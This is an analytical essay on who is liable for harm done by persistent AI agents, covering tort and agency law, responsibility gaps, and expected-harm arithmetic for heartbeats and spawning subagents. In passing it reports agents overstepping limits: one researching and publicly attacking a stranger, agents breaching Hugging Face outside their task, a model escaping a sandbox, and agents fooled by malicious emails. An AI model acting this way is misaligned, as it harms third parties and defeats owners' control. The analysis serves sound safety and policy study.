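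Employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of the job, even against orders. The reasons are that they profit from the work, choose and direct the worker, and can insure themselves. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), an English case about a pedestrian hit by a cart, the judge said that an employer is liable if the driver goes out of his way on the employer's business, but not if the driver is "on a frolic of his own".

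An employer's liability for an employee's acts is the closest fit to a standing instruction. The household agent's email to the swimming club and its timer for 17:40 were plainly part of its job. The attack on Shambaugh grew out of a dispute about another agent's work, and that agent's job included blogging and answering comments. A court might well hold an employer liable if a human employee did the same.

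But a driver goes on a frolic for private reasons, such as seeing a friend, and an agent has no private life. The law professor Margaret Jane Radin wrote in 2000 that outside science fiction a computer will not go on a frolic. Her claim is harder to accept after agents attacked Hugging Face, since some acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, though it was not really a private errand. If courts dropped the frolic exception for software, an owner would be liable for whatever an agent did, including anything a stranger's email tricked it into doing. The threat of being sued or sacked also gives employees a reason to behave, but an agent cannot be sued.

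### Whether anyone is to blame

These rules settle who pays. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can deserve blame. Andreas Matthias made the case in *The responsibility gap* (2004), and it can be set out in four steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they control it, which means knowing how it will behave and being able to change that.
2. A machine that learns acts on rules that its maker did not write and its operator cannot predict.
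3. So neither of them controls what it does.
4. So neither is responsible for it, and nobody else is.

The second step describes persistent agents fairly well. Matthias was writing about machines that change as they learn, and an agent's saved notes can change its behavior in a similar way. The household agent's owner could not have predicted the 17:40 wake-up and was not there to cancel it, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for a letter can at least read it before sending it.

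The first step is much more doubtful. We blame a keeper who leaves the tiger's cage open, even though the keeper doesn't know whom it will bite. We also blame a driver who falls asleep at the wheel, who has no control at the moment of the crash but chose to drive while tired.

A person can be responsible for an agent's act without being able to predict it. Responsibility plausibly does require knowing what kind of harm might happen and being able to prevent it, but for most agents, someone has that much control. For example, someone who tells an agent to answer its critics without asking first can expect that it will sooner or later write something rude or false.

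A smaller gap in responsibility remains for harms of a kind that no reasonable person would have expected. Before February 2026, few owners of a bug-fixing agent would have worried that it might research a stranger's life and attack him. Since then, they have had a well-publicised reason to worry. Such gaps tend to close once the first case is in the news, but this does not help the first victim.

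Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers could not predict this attack, and may have warned that such attacks were possible. The commander never ordered it. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense, because it can't suffer. Sparrow believes a war can be just only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

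Sparrow's conclusion, however, partly undermines his argument. If it is wrong to send out a weapon whose actions nobody can answer for, then a commander who does so has done something wrong and can answer for that. Sparrow could reply that answering for a reckless decision is not the same as answering for these particular killings. The reply is somewhat persuasive, and it also applies to the AI-controlled gun in the garden, whose owner was reckless but never decided to shoot the boy at the door.

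Deborah Johnson rejects the move from step three to step four. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), she argues that responsibility for a technology depends on arrangements people make while developing it, and that they can ensure someone is responsible. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) adds that responsibility has several parts, which concern whether an act reflects someone's character, whether someone owes an explanation, and whether someone should face sanctions. The post about Shambaugh may reveal little about what the agent's owner thought of him, but the owner still owes an explanation for telling the agent not to ask.

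Johnson and Tigard are convincing about duties and compensation, but less so about blame. A government could pick a citizen at random to pay for all the harm that agents do. Victims could then be compensated, but nobody would think that this citizen had done anything wrong. Legislators can decide who pays, but whether anyone deserves blame depends on what the owner and the maker could have expected. Payment is most of what people want for a lost photo collection, but not for a bombed column of prisoners.

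### What legal scholars propose

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) draws on agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, called principals. Whether a principal is liable for an agent's wrongs often depends on how much control the principal had, and Kolt quotes a warning about copying this rule directly. Under that rule, an owner who never checked on an AI agent would be safer in court than one who supervised it carefully. MJ Rathbun's owner, for example, could have cited the instruction "you respond, dont ask me" as a defence.

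Kolt prefers to consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. He also borrows the rule that principals are liable for carelessness in choosing, training or supervising an agent. That rule normally covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt is unsure whether the limit suits software this hard to predict. The limit spares owners from paying for harm that no care could have prevented, but it would also leave victims of the strangest failures without compensation.

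*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) starts from laws that depend on a state of mind. In the United States, for example, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. A program has no intentions, so its owner might escape liability by never reading what it publishes.

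Their solution is to presume that the program intends the foreseeable results of its actions, and to hold the people behind it to the standard of a reasonable person. They argue that the law requires strict proof of intention mainly to avoid scaring people away from lawful speech, a concern that doesn't apply to a program because it can't be scared. But the threat of liability can still scare owners, some of whom will use agents for lawful speech.

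Ayres and Balkin's discussion of defamation deals mostly with the companies that design language models, which they compare to makers of a defective product. For users, they mainly consider a person who types a prompt and then decides whether to publish the answer. An agent with its own blog publishes without anyone making that decision. Their broader principle, that nobody should owe less care by using an AI agent in place of a human one, still covers this case. It extends the rule from the Brineys' shotgun case to ordinary business. The principle is hardly controversial in contract law, where a Connecticut statute they quote allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew of it.

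Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, think that both of these approaches take the word "agent" too seriously. They worry that talk of a program's intentions could lead to legal personhood for software, and that companies would then use it to avoid responsibility. Air Canada came close to trying this after its chatbot wrongly told a customer he could have a discount. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the idea in 2024.

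They use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve. Other programs can restrict what an agent may do through them, training can make it more loyal to its user, and better explanations can help the user reverse its mistakes. They complain that Kolt offers technologists nothing this concrete. Their approach seems right for preventing harm, and a limit on deleting files would have helped the family more than a lawsuit. But if the limit failed, courts would still need a rule about who pays.

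The three articles differ less than they appear to. Kolt does not propose applying agency law directly to software, and Ayres and Balkin insist that people are the responsible parties. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, likewise argue that courts can attribute an AI system's conduct to someone without making the system a legal person.

A deeper problem is that all of them need a person whom a court can find. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the abstract of an article by Shruti Rajagopalan, who points out that companies, Hindu idols and rivers have all had legal personality. Each had human officeholders whom a court could question or replace. AI agents can act without any legal status and sometimes without an identifiable human, as Shambaugh discovered. Komaitis and Chowdhury write in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* (2026) that it should be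 possible to check who authorised an agent, for what and for how long.

### The gardener's invoices

A hypothetical case shows where the rules differ. A self-employed gardener looks after 30 holiday homes whose owners are rarely there. The gardener visits each home weekly, charges €50 per visit, and has the visits in a calendar as repeating entries. An agent has the standing instruction "Every Friday, invoice each client for the visits in the calendar. Chase anyone who is late."

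In one version of the case, the gardener takes a job elsewhere and forgets about the agent, and in the other the gardener dies. In both, the visits stop, but the calendar entries continue and the agent keeps running. Over eight Fridays it sends 240 invoices totalling €12,000. Ten clients pay automatically and lose €4,000 between them. In the seventh week the agent passes an unpaid account to a debt collector, and that client spends €300 on a lawyer.

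Most of the money is easy to recover. Legal systems generally let people reclaim what they paid by mistake for work that nobody did, even if no one was at fault. The ten clients can claim their €4,000 back from the gardener or, in the second version, from the estate. They would have trouble only if the estate had run out of money.

The lawyer's bill is harder. The table shows who would probably owe the €300 under each rule, although the details vary between countries.

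| Rule | The gardener forgot | The gardener died |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary carelessness | The gardener | The executor, if they should have known about the agent |
| Spring guns | Nobody, because sending invoices is lawful | Nobody |
| Dangerous animals | Nobody, unless courts extend the rule to financial loss | The same; the estate if they do |
| Employer's liability | The gardener | Unclear, because the employer is dead |
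| The European Union's directive | Nobody, because the client lost only money | Nobody |
| Kolt's test | The gardener, perhaps the company hosting the agent | The host or the executor |
| Ayres and Balkin's standards | The gardener, and the host if it ignored an obvious risk | The host on the same condition, perhaps the estate |

Under the rules about employees, Kolt's test, and the standards of Ayres and Balkin, the forgetful gardener is probably responsible, because the gardener could have cancelled the agent and didn't. The only real dispute is whether hiring a debt collector was part of the agent's job.

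Desai and Riedl illustrate how agency law would approach this with an assistant who has to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant chooses a $150 courier over a $75 one, and probably had authority to do so, because the instruction left the method open and the choice was reasonable. "Chase anyone who is late" also leaves the method open, so using the debt collector was arguably within the agent's authority too.

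The comparison with an employee fails once the gardener dies. In agency law, as Desai and Riedl note, a principal must remain able throughout to assess the agent's work, give instructions and end the relationship. The forgetful gardener could do all of that only while alive. A human bookkeeper who went on billing after the funeral would be liable herself. If the AI agent kept sending invoices, even after reading a message of condolence in the gardener's mailbox, there would be nobody to sue in the bookkeeper's place.

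Under England's Animals Act 1971, someone who stops owning or possessing an animal remains its keeper until another person takes over. If a gardener died and left an agent sending invoices, a similar rule would make the estate responsible until somebody switched the agent off or took it over. But the executor might not know the agent existed, and would have to find it among the gardener's accounts. The company hosting it would know it was running, but not that the gardener had died. The invoices would probably stop when the bank froze the card that paid for the agent.

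## The argument that harm grows in step with use

Over eight Fridays the forgetful gardener's agent sent 240 invoices, and in all that time the gardener asked it for nothing. A common way of estimating harm from a tool would put the expected harm for those weeks at zero, because it multiplies the number of uses by the risk of each one:

expected harm = n × p × s

Here n is the number of requests, p is the chance that a request leads to harm, and s is the average loss when it does. "Expected" means the average over many repetitions. Suppose a shop's chatbot answers 50,000 questions a month, one answer in 10,000 misleads a customer, and each misled customer loses €40. On average, five customers are misled each month and lose €200 in total. If customers ask half as many questions, the expected losses halve, and if they stop asking, there are none.

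Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply the same arithmetic to language models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. If people send a model a million queries a day, and each has at least a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, the model will produce at least one harmful output a day on average. They also put 313 harmful questions to five models trained to be safe. One of these, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it gave one answer to each and always chose the most likely next word. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each question, at least one was harmful for 74% of the questions. For many questions, p was tiny but not zero, so a harmful answer became likely once n was large enough.

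The multiplication is sound, but the argument also relies on the empirical claim that every chance of harm comes with a request. This claim is the count part of the act-only-when-used condition.

### Deaths per mile

Road safety statistics measure use in miles driven rather than requests. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, estimated that 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*). Americans therefore drove about 3.3 trillion miles that year.

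A rate like this can be used to forecast deaths from mileage. In 2024, 39,254 people died in US traffic crashes. AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA: Traffic Deaths Declined Significantly in 2025* reports that Americans drove 29.8 billion more miles in 2025, an increase of 0.9%. A forecast using the 2024 rate would have been about 39,600 deaths, roughly 3,000 too many, because the rate had fallen. It seems to have kept falling. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates that deaths in the first quarter of 2026 were 4.3% lower than a year earlier, although people drove 11.1 billion more miles. So forecasters have to keep measuring p, but even with a year-old rate, the forecast for 2025 would have been within 10% of the actual number.

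A government can also use this rate to limit harm by limiting driving. If Americans drove 10% fewer miles and the death rate per mile stayed the same, about 3,700 fewer people would die each year. The government wouldn't need to know why cars crash, and cars that weren't driven would add nothing to the total.

### A second term for wake-ups

A persistent agent has chances to do harm that the number of requests leaves out. A second term can count them:

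expected harm = (n × p + w × T × q) × s

In the new term, w is the number of unrequested wake-ups per day, T is the number of days the agents run, and q is the chance that an unrequested wake-up leads to harm. For a group of agents, n and w are group totals.

If 1,000 households use the agent described earlier for 30 days, and each owner makes three requests a day, the agents receive 90,000 requests. The values of p and q here are invented, because nobody has measured them. If one request in 10,000 leads to harm, we should expect 9 harmful events. Each agent also has 48 heartbeats a day, or 1.44 million in total across all households. If one heartbeat in 50,000 leads to harm, we should expect 28.8 more harmful events.

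In this example, each wake-up is one-fifth as likely as a request to cause harm, but there are sixteen times as many wake-ups, so in total they cause about three times as much harm. They would cause less harm than the requests only if q, the chance that a wake-up causes harm, were below 1 in 160,000.

Suppose the owners stop making requests but leave the agents on. The first term drops to zero, but the 28.8 events remain. The table compares this with other changes, using the same invented chances.

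| Change | Events from requests | Events from wake-ups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 28.8 | 37.8 |
| Owners make half as many requests | 4.5 | 28.8 | 33.3 |
| Owners make no requests | 0 | 28.8 | 28.8 |
| Heartbeats only from 08:00 to 22:00 | 9 | 16.8 | 25.8 |
| One wake-up a week | 9 | 0.09 | 9.1 |

A weekly wake-up is realistic. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* quotes a manager at Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, whose teams use agents to turn spreadsheets into reports every week or month. At that pace the second term becomes very small, although a run that writes a whole report probably has more chances to go wrong than one that only checks a mailbox.

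The formula uses the same s for both terms, which may be wrong. A mistake at 03:30 could do more harm than one at noon because nobody notices it until morning, or less if the agent does only trivial things at night.

For a plain heartbeat, the owner can work out w beforehand. T is harder to know in advance, since an agent without an end date may keep running after its owner has lost interest. When emails wake the agent, other people also help determine w. OpenAI's limit for runs started by outside events is 720 a day. If every agent in the example ran that often, the same q would give 432 harmful events a month.

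### Failures per demand and failures per hour

Safety engineers dealt with this choice of unit long before anyone sold AI agents. An emergency shut-off valve in a gas plant may do nothing for ten years before it is needed, so engineers need to know how likely it is to fail at that moment. A controller that keeps a machine's speed within safe limits works all the time, with no separate occasions to count, so they need to know how often it fails per hour.

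IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, measures failure in two ways. Intertek (2026), a testing and certification company, explains that engineers typically assess systems with rare demands by their average probability of failure on demand, and systems with frequent or continuous demands by their dangerous failures per hour. The standard divides each measure into four safety integrity levels, which are listed side by side on a poster from PR electronics, a maker of industrial instruments.

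| Level | Rare demands: chance of failure per demand | Frequent or continuous: chance of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (strictest) | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |

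Each hourly figure is one ten-thousandth of the figure beside it. A year has 8,760 hours, so the two columns roughly agree for a system that has to act about once a year.

Engineers need to know how often demands come to convert between the units. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the relation for rare demands as PFDavg = h / d, where PFDavg is the average chance of failure per demand, h is the rate of hazardous events and d is the rate of demands. If the shut-off valve fails on one demand in 2,000, which puts it at level 3, and the plant needs it once in ten years, it will fail when needed about once in 20,000 years, or 175 million hours.

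If the plant changes so that it needs the valve every day, and the chance of failure per demand stays at 1 in 2,000, the valve will fail about once in five and a half years, or once in 48,000 hours. That is worse than the loosest level in the hourly column. The valve hasn't deteriorated, but the plant now depends on it much more often, which the figure per demand doesn't show.

The same conversion works for the household agent's invented figures. Three requests a day, each with a 1 in 10,000 risk of harm, give one harmful event every 80,000 hours on average. Two wake-ups an hour, each with a 1 in 50,000 risk, give one every 25,000 hours. Combined, the two sources give one about every 19,000 hours. A test that reported only the risk per request would be accurate for requests but would leave out most of the harm.

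The standard's way of counting failures can be applied to an assistant that might delete some photos, but its levels can't, because they rate equipment meant to prevent accidents. A demand on the valve comes from rising pressure in the plant rather than from a person's request, so engineers had no reason to use human requests as the unit.

### Runs that start other runs

So far each request or wake-up has led to a single run. An agent that can spawn may turn one run into many. Suppose each run starts m others on average, and each of those does the same. The first run leads to m runs, then m², then m³, so the expected total is

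1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m)

as long as m is below 1. At m = 0.5 the expected total is 2 runs, and at m = 0.9 it is 10. From m = 1 upwards the sum has no finite value unless something caps it. Mathematicians call this a branching process, and it also describes how an infection spreads.

If spawned runs are as risky as the runs that start them, the 37.8 harmful events in the household example rise to 75.6 at m = 0.5 and 378 at m = 0.9, even though the owners' requests and timers stay the same. Small changes in m matter more as m approaches 1, so a software update that moved m from 0.9 to 0.95 would double the total to 756.

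The average can also mislead. Suppose each run has a 45% chance of starting two others and otherwise starts none, so that m is 0.9. Then 55% of first runs start nothing, and the average of ten comes from a minority of very large trees. Someone who tried the agent a few times might well see nothing unusual.

In *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, Wang (2026) calculates the chance that a tree of runs contains at least one harmful run. Suppose each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing harm. If m, the average number of further runs each run starts, is 0.5, the chance for the tree is about 2 in 10,000. If each run is instead equally likely to start two others or none, m is 1 and the chance for the tree is about 1.4%. In that case, making each run 100 times less likely to do harm would make the tree only about 10 times less likely to contain a harmful run.

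When m, the average number of runs each run starts, is above 1 and nothing limits growth, the chance that a tree of runs does harm has a floor. For example, if three runs in four start two others and the rest start none, m is 1.5. One tree in three still dies out, but the rest grow forever. A tree that grows forever eventually does harm if the chance per run is above zero, so the chance of harm is at least two in three, however small the chance per run.

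Wang proposes separating runs that only think from runs that can do damage. An agent might start five helpers, each with a 10% chance of getting permission to send or delete anything. The total number of helpers grows quickly, but for runs with that permission m is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the expected number of them is 2. This assumes that helpers can't do damage without permission, but OpenAI's long-running model has already escaped a sandbox.

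### What stops the tree from growing

No real tree of agents grows forever, because each run uses computing time that somebody pays for. Several makers also set limits that take effect much sooner. The table lists the default limits given in OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* and OpenAI's developer documentation. Claude Code also has workflows, in which a script coordinates many agents, and *Dynamic Workflows (Claude Code)* gives their limits.

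| System | Layers below the main agent | Agents active at once | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 5 | 5 children for each agent | None stated |
| Claude Code subagents | 3 | 20 in a session | No limit |
| Claude Code workflows | None stated | 16 in a run | 1,000 in a run |
| OpenAI multi-agent | No fixed limit | 3 | No fixed limit |

A limit on layers makes the expected total finite whatever m is. If every agent starts two others, three layers below the main agent give 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 agents, and five layers give 63. In theory, OpenClaw's limits still allow 3,905 subagents at the same time, with five children each through five layers.

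A limit on how many agents work at once restricts the speed of growth but doesn't cap the total. If 20 subagents are always running and each takes two minutes, a session completes 600 an hour for as long as it lasts. The count then rises steadily instead of multiplying, which is a large improvement, but the total depends on T again. The workflow limit of 1,000 is the only one in the table that caps the total, and its stated purpose is to guard against runaway loops.

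Budgets can also end a tree of agents. Claude Code's subagents count toward the user's usage limits. Workflows use considerably more of that allowance than an ordinary session, according to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, so the program asks the user to confirm the first one. Developers who build agents on a hosting platform may have to set their own limits, because the platform's may be far too high to help. Cloudflare allows a single account to run tens of millions of agents at once, according to its *Limits* page.

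These caps apply to agents, so a limit on subagents does not cover ordinary background programs that an agent starts, such as the two endless scripts in *Agents of Chaos*.

### Metering runs instead of requests

A defender of the original argument can reply that only the unit of exposure has changed, from human requests to agent runs. We can count runs whether or not a person requested them. On this view, harm grows in step with the number of runs, so capping the runs also caps the harm.

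The argument still largely holds when agents act between requests. Little has changed for the company that supplies the model, because a heartbeat, which a timer triggers, reaches the model as a query like any other. If timers sent the million queries a day in Angell and colleagues' example, the expected number of harmful outputs would be the same.

n and w differ in who can cap them. A company that limits its staff to ten requests a day caps n but not w. Capping w requires someone to change the agent's schedule or limit its runs, and for an agent on a private computer that person is usually the owner.

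The measure of use also has to be related to harm, and computing cost is only weakly related to it. OpenClaw estimated that a wake-up in an earlier version of its heartbeat used about 100,000 tokens if the model received the full conversation history, but only 2,000 to 5,000 in a fresh session. An owner who switched to fresh sessions would cut the bill at least twentyfold, but the agent could still send the same emails and delete the same files. Counting runs is somewhat better, but it counts the empty check at 03:30 the same as the email to the swimming club.

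A more sensible measure would count the actions that can do damage, such as payments, deletions and messages to other people. Wang describes a budget of this kind. The owner decides on an acceptable chance of any harm, say 1%, and the software subtracts each risky action's chance of harm from that budget before allowing the action. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing harm, the agent can take 100 before it has to stop or ask. An agent whose only risky action is sending one email a day would use up the budget in a little over three months.

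The chance that at least one of several failures happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. So the 1% limit holds however many runs the agent starts, even if their failures are connected.

But the charges have to be accurate, and Wang shows how they can be too low. Suppose half of the actions an agent considers are harmless and the other half each have a 2% chance of doing harm. A charge of 1% per action is correct on average. But if the agent passes only the risky ones to a helper that can act, every action the helper takes has a 2% chance of doing harm, and the budget allows twice as much expected harm as it appears to. Wang's results come from proofs and simulations, and nobody knows what the charges should be for real agents.

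### Wake-ups that do nothing

Agents have nothing to do on most wake-ups, so q may be far lower than 1 in 50,000. Makers also try to keep agents from acting on those runs. OpenClaw's earlier heartbeat did not run the model if its checklist file was empty, and its standard prompt included an instruction not to "infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats". Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats* describes a similar prompt for Hermes, with instructions to reply briefly and stop when nothing meaningful has changed. The low risk scores that Anthropic found for heartbeat actions also suggest that q is low.

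Of the household agent's 48 heartbeats that day, two led to an action, the email and the new timer. Suppose that idle heartbeats are safe and that the other two are each as risky as a request. Then q is 2/48 of 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 240,000, and the 1,000 agents would be expected to cause 6 harmful events a month from heartbeats instead of 28.8. That is fewer than the 9 from requests.

So the objection is right that wake-ups need not cause most of the harm. The figure of 28.8 came from an invented value of q, and 6 is at least as plausible. But even with the lower figure, that harm would remain if every owner stopped making requests.

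An action after a wake-up is also probably riskier than one after a request. The owner writes the request, but a stranger may have written the email that the agent finds at 10:00. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewordings of a question could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A single value of q therefore averages over wake-ups with very different risks.

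Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each query its own chance pᵢ of producing the unwanted behaviour. The chance that it happens at least once is then

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

and much of it often comes from the few queries with the largest pᵢ. In an invented case, 100 of the 1.44 million wake-ups involve a malicious email that works one time in ten, and the others are completely safe. We should expect 10 harmful events. A tester who examined 1,000 wake-ups at random would have a 93% chance of not meeting a single malicious email.

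Simple counting can't settle the question either, because testers would need about 720,000 wake-ups without harm to show with 95% confidence that q, the chance of harm per wake-up, is below 1 in 240,000. One agent would take 41 years to complete that many.

Jones and colleagues use a faster method. They estimate each test query's chance of producing the behaviour and extrapolate from the queries most likely to produce it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Something similar could work for heartbeats, but the method assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones. Testers would therefore need mailboxes like the ones agents will read, including scams that haven't appeared yet.

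### Agents that fail together

Agents built on the same model may make the same mistake at the same time. This changes how many events occur in a typical month and in a bad month, but not the expected number, because averages add up the same way whether or not the events are connected.

If the 1,000 agents fail independently and cause an average of 28.8 harmful events a month, most months have between 18 and 40. Suppose instead that they share one flaw. Each month there is a 2.88% chance that something, perhaps a model update or an email that reaches every household, triggers the flaw and causes all 1,000 agents to do harm once. The average is still 28.8, but 97% of months have no harm, and there is about an even chance that two years pass without any. An owner, insurer or regulator who looked at those two years would conclude that the agents were safe.

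The losses may also be larger when they happen at the same time. A bank can reverse one mistaken payment in an afternoon, but reversing a thousand made on the same day could take weeks, so s rises as well.

Road deaths are a poor guide here. About 100 people die on US roads on an average day, and because drivers' mistakes are mostly unconnected, no single day comes close to the yearly total. The agents in the Hugging Face breach were working together, so the breach was more like the shared flaw.

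Safety engineers call this common cause failure. Suppose a plant has two shut-off valves, and each fails on one demand in 100. If they fail independently, both will fail on one demand in 10,000. But if one failure in twenty has a cause that disables both, such as a power cut, both will fail on about one demand in 1,700, and the second valve adds much less protection than it would if failures were independent. An annex to IEC 61508 (IEC, 2010) covers how to estimate such failures in hardware. SINTEF's *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (2010), a handbook from a Norwegian research institute, also models them for systems with backup parts.

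If an owner has a second agent check the first one's emails, and both agents run on the same model, a message that fools the first may well fool the second.

A shared flaw also limits how much safer runs can reduce the total risk. Wang points out that if there is a chance γ that all the agents have a flaw that is certain to cause harm, the total risk can never fall below γ, however reliable each run is otherwise. With γ at 1%, lowering the chance of harm per run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million would still leave a total risk of at least 1%. Reducing that minimum requires finding the flaw. Because the agents share it, the model's maker can then often correct it for all 1,000 households at once.

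## The arguments that slow adoption limits harm and that a tool can be put away

A common reassurance about agents is that it takes years for a thousand users to become a million. People have to hear about a product, learn to trust it and fit it into their lives, which gives makers and regulators time to fix what goes wrong for the first users. Another reassurance is that people who dislike what an agent does can stop using it, as they would put away a hammer. The argument from slow adoption depends on the count part of the act-only-when-used condition, because it assumes that the number of users is a guide to how much the technology does. The argument from putting the tool away depends on the stop part, because it assumes that an agent stops acting when people stop using it.

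### Why AI may spread slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will be adopted slowly. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control. They distinguish inventing a method, such as the language model, from building products with it and from people choosing to use those products. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden improvement in models need not suddenly change anyone's life.

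Electricity is one of the precedents cited for slow adoption. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station opened, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factories gained little from it until their owners rearranged them around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Adoption is even slower where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do or what will happen to them, such as whether a child is at risk of maltreatment. Most used decades-old statistical techniques. Epic's software for predicting sepsis shows why people are cautious. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

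Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow adoption limits harm because the risks of AI come mainly from deploying it. Before an organisation lets a system make important decisions, the system has to prove reliable in less important ones. Regulators might act too late if adoption were very fast, but in 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no examples of rapid adoption in consequential tasks. They therefore call the adoption rate of new applications "a key metric to track". Narayanan sums up the premise as "Adoption happens at human speed" in slides hosted by the World Bank.

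Narayanan (2026) still holds this view. He told machine learning researchers in a talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the framework is correct unless a discontinuity arrives, such as AI systems that improve themselves. He added that "normal" does not mean as mundane as a hammer or a toothbrush.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* explains that slow adoption does not limit every kind of harm. Its authors use slow adoption to predict effects on jobs. For deliberate misuse, they look instead at whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to change how it works.

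The attack on Scott Shambaugh suggests that this exception should cover accidents too. Matplotlib had not adopted agents, but one hobbyist had, and if the hobbyist's account is true, nobody intended an attack. A hospital's caution protects its patients from the hospital's own software but not from a stranger's agent with an email account.

The evidence from electricity has a related weakness, since it concerns benefits rather than harm. Bad wiring can burn down a factory even if its new motors save no money. Agents could likewise cause harm well before they raise productivity.

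### What adoption figures leave out

Narayanan and Kapoor already warn against measuring adoption by the number of users alone. A study they cite found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most used it infrequently, so it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours, or between 12 and 84 minutes of a 40-hour week. These figures are old, but it still matters to measure how much people use AI.

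For a chatbot, the hours people spend with it are a reasonable guide to how much it does. For a persistent agent they are a poor one, because an agent that works all night adds nothing to anyone's hours of use. A better measure of activity would be

activity = N × k × r

where N is the number of owners, k is the number of agents per owner and r is the number of runs per agent per day. Suppose that over a year the number of owners grows by 10%, the average owner goes from one agent to two, and the usual heartbeat goes from every 30 minutes to every 15. Activity is then 1.1 × 2 × 2 = 4.4 times as high. A survey that asked people whether they used an agent would report growth of 10%, and one that asked how long they spent with it might report no growth at all.

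N may well grow at human speed, but k and r can change much faster. If an update shortened OpenClaw's usual heartbeat from 30 minutes to ten for everyone, the number of heartbeats would triple overnight without any new owners.

Narayanan's own recent work describes how the time people spend using agents can differ from the time the agents spend working. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan describe the basic model of working with agents as delegation, in which a person gives the agent a task, walks away and comes back later to check. They would prefer agents that people steer continuously. If designers took that advice, hours of human use would again give some indication of how much agents do.

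In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined an extreme case of delegation in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter named after Kapoor and Narayanan's essay. Google claimed that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, using 2.6 billion tokens at a cost of $916.92. They criticised the claim, partly because the prompt was thousands of lines long and Google did not say exactly what counted as human help. But they accepted that the case adds to the evidence that agents can work almost unaided for very long periods on some kinds of task.

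One good reply in defense of the adoption argument is that an agent that acts often doesn't necessarily have the power to do much. A bank that won't let a chatbot make payments won't let an agent make them either, however often it runs. The caution that makes hospitals and banks slow to adopt agents also makes them slow to grant permissions, so the argument largely holds where the stakes are highest.

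The other reply is that busy agents reveal faults early. If 1,000 early owners generate as many runs as 17,000 people making requests, a fault that occurs once in a million runs will appear while there are still only 1,000 owners. Shambaugh's case gave every owner a warning when agents of this kind were still new. More activity per owner therefore has some benefit, but only for faults that somebody notices and reports.

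The adoption rate no longer works as a warning signal, because a regulator who watches it, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, could miss most of the growth in activity described above.

### Eighty-eight agents per owner

The most widely quoted figure for k comes from Moltbook, a social site where AI agents post, comment and vote. In January 2026 the security firm Wiz found that anyone could read and change the site's database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database listed 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner.

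The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* interprets this as heavy centralisation behind an impressive total. That is a fair description of the accounts, but the figure is much less useful as an estimate of how many agents people run, because an account need not have an agent behind it. The site did not limit how fast anyone could register, so a short script could have created millions of accounts. People could also post while posing as agents. Gal Nagli of Wiz wrote, in a passage quoted by Fortune (2026), that the site could not check whether an agent "was actually AI or just a human with a script".

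The average could also be far from typical. If one person's script had registered 1.4 million of the accounts, everybody else would have had about six each. Some of the 1.5 million agents may never have had an owner, because each agent's record contained a separate token for claiming ownership. Wiz's count doesn't separate out unclaimed agents or show how many agents were active. The database held 4,060 private conversations, about one for every 370 registered agents. This is only weak evidence that many accounts did little, because agents mostly talked in public posts.

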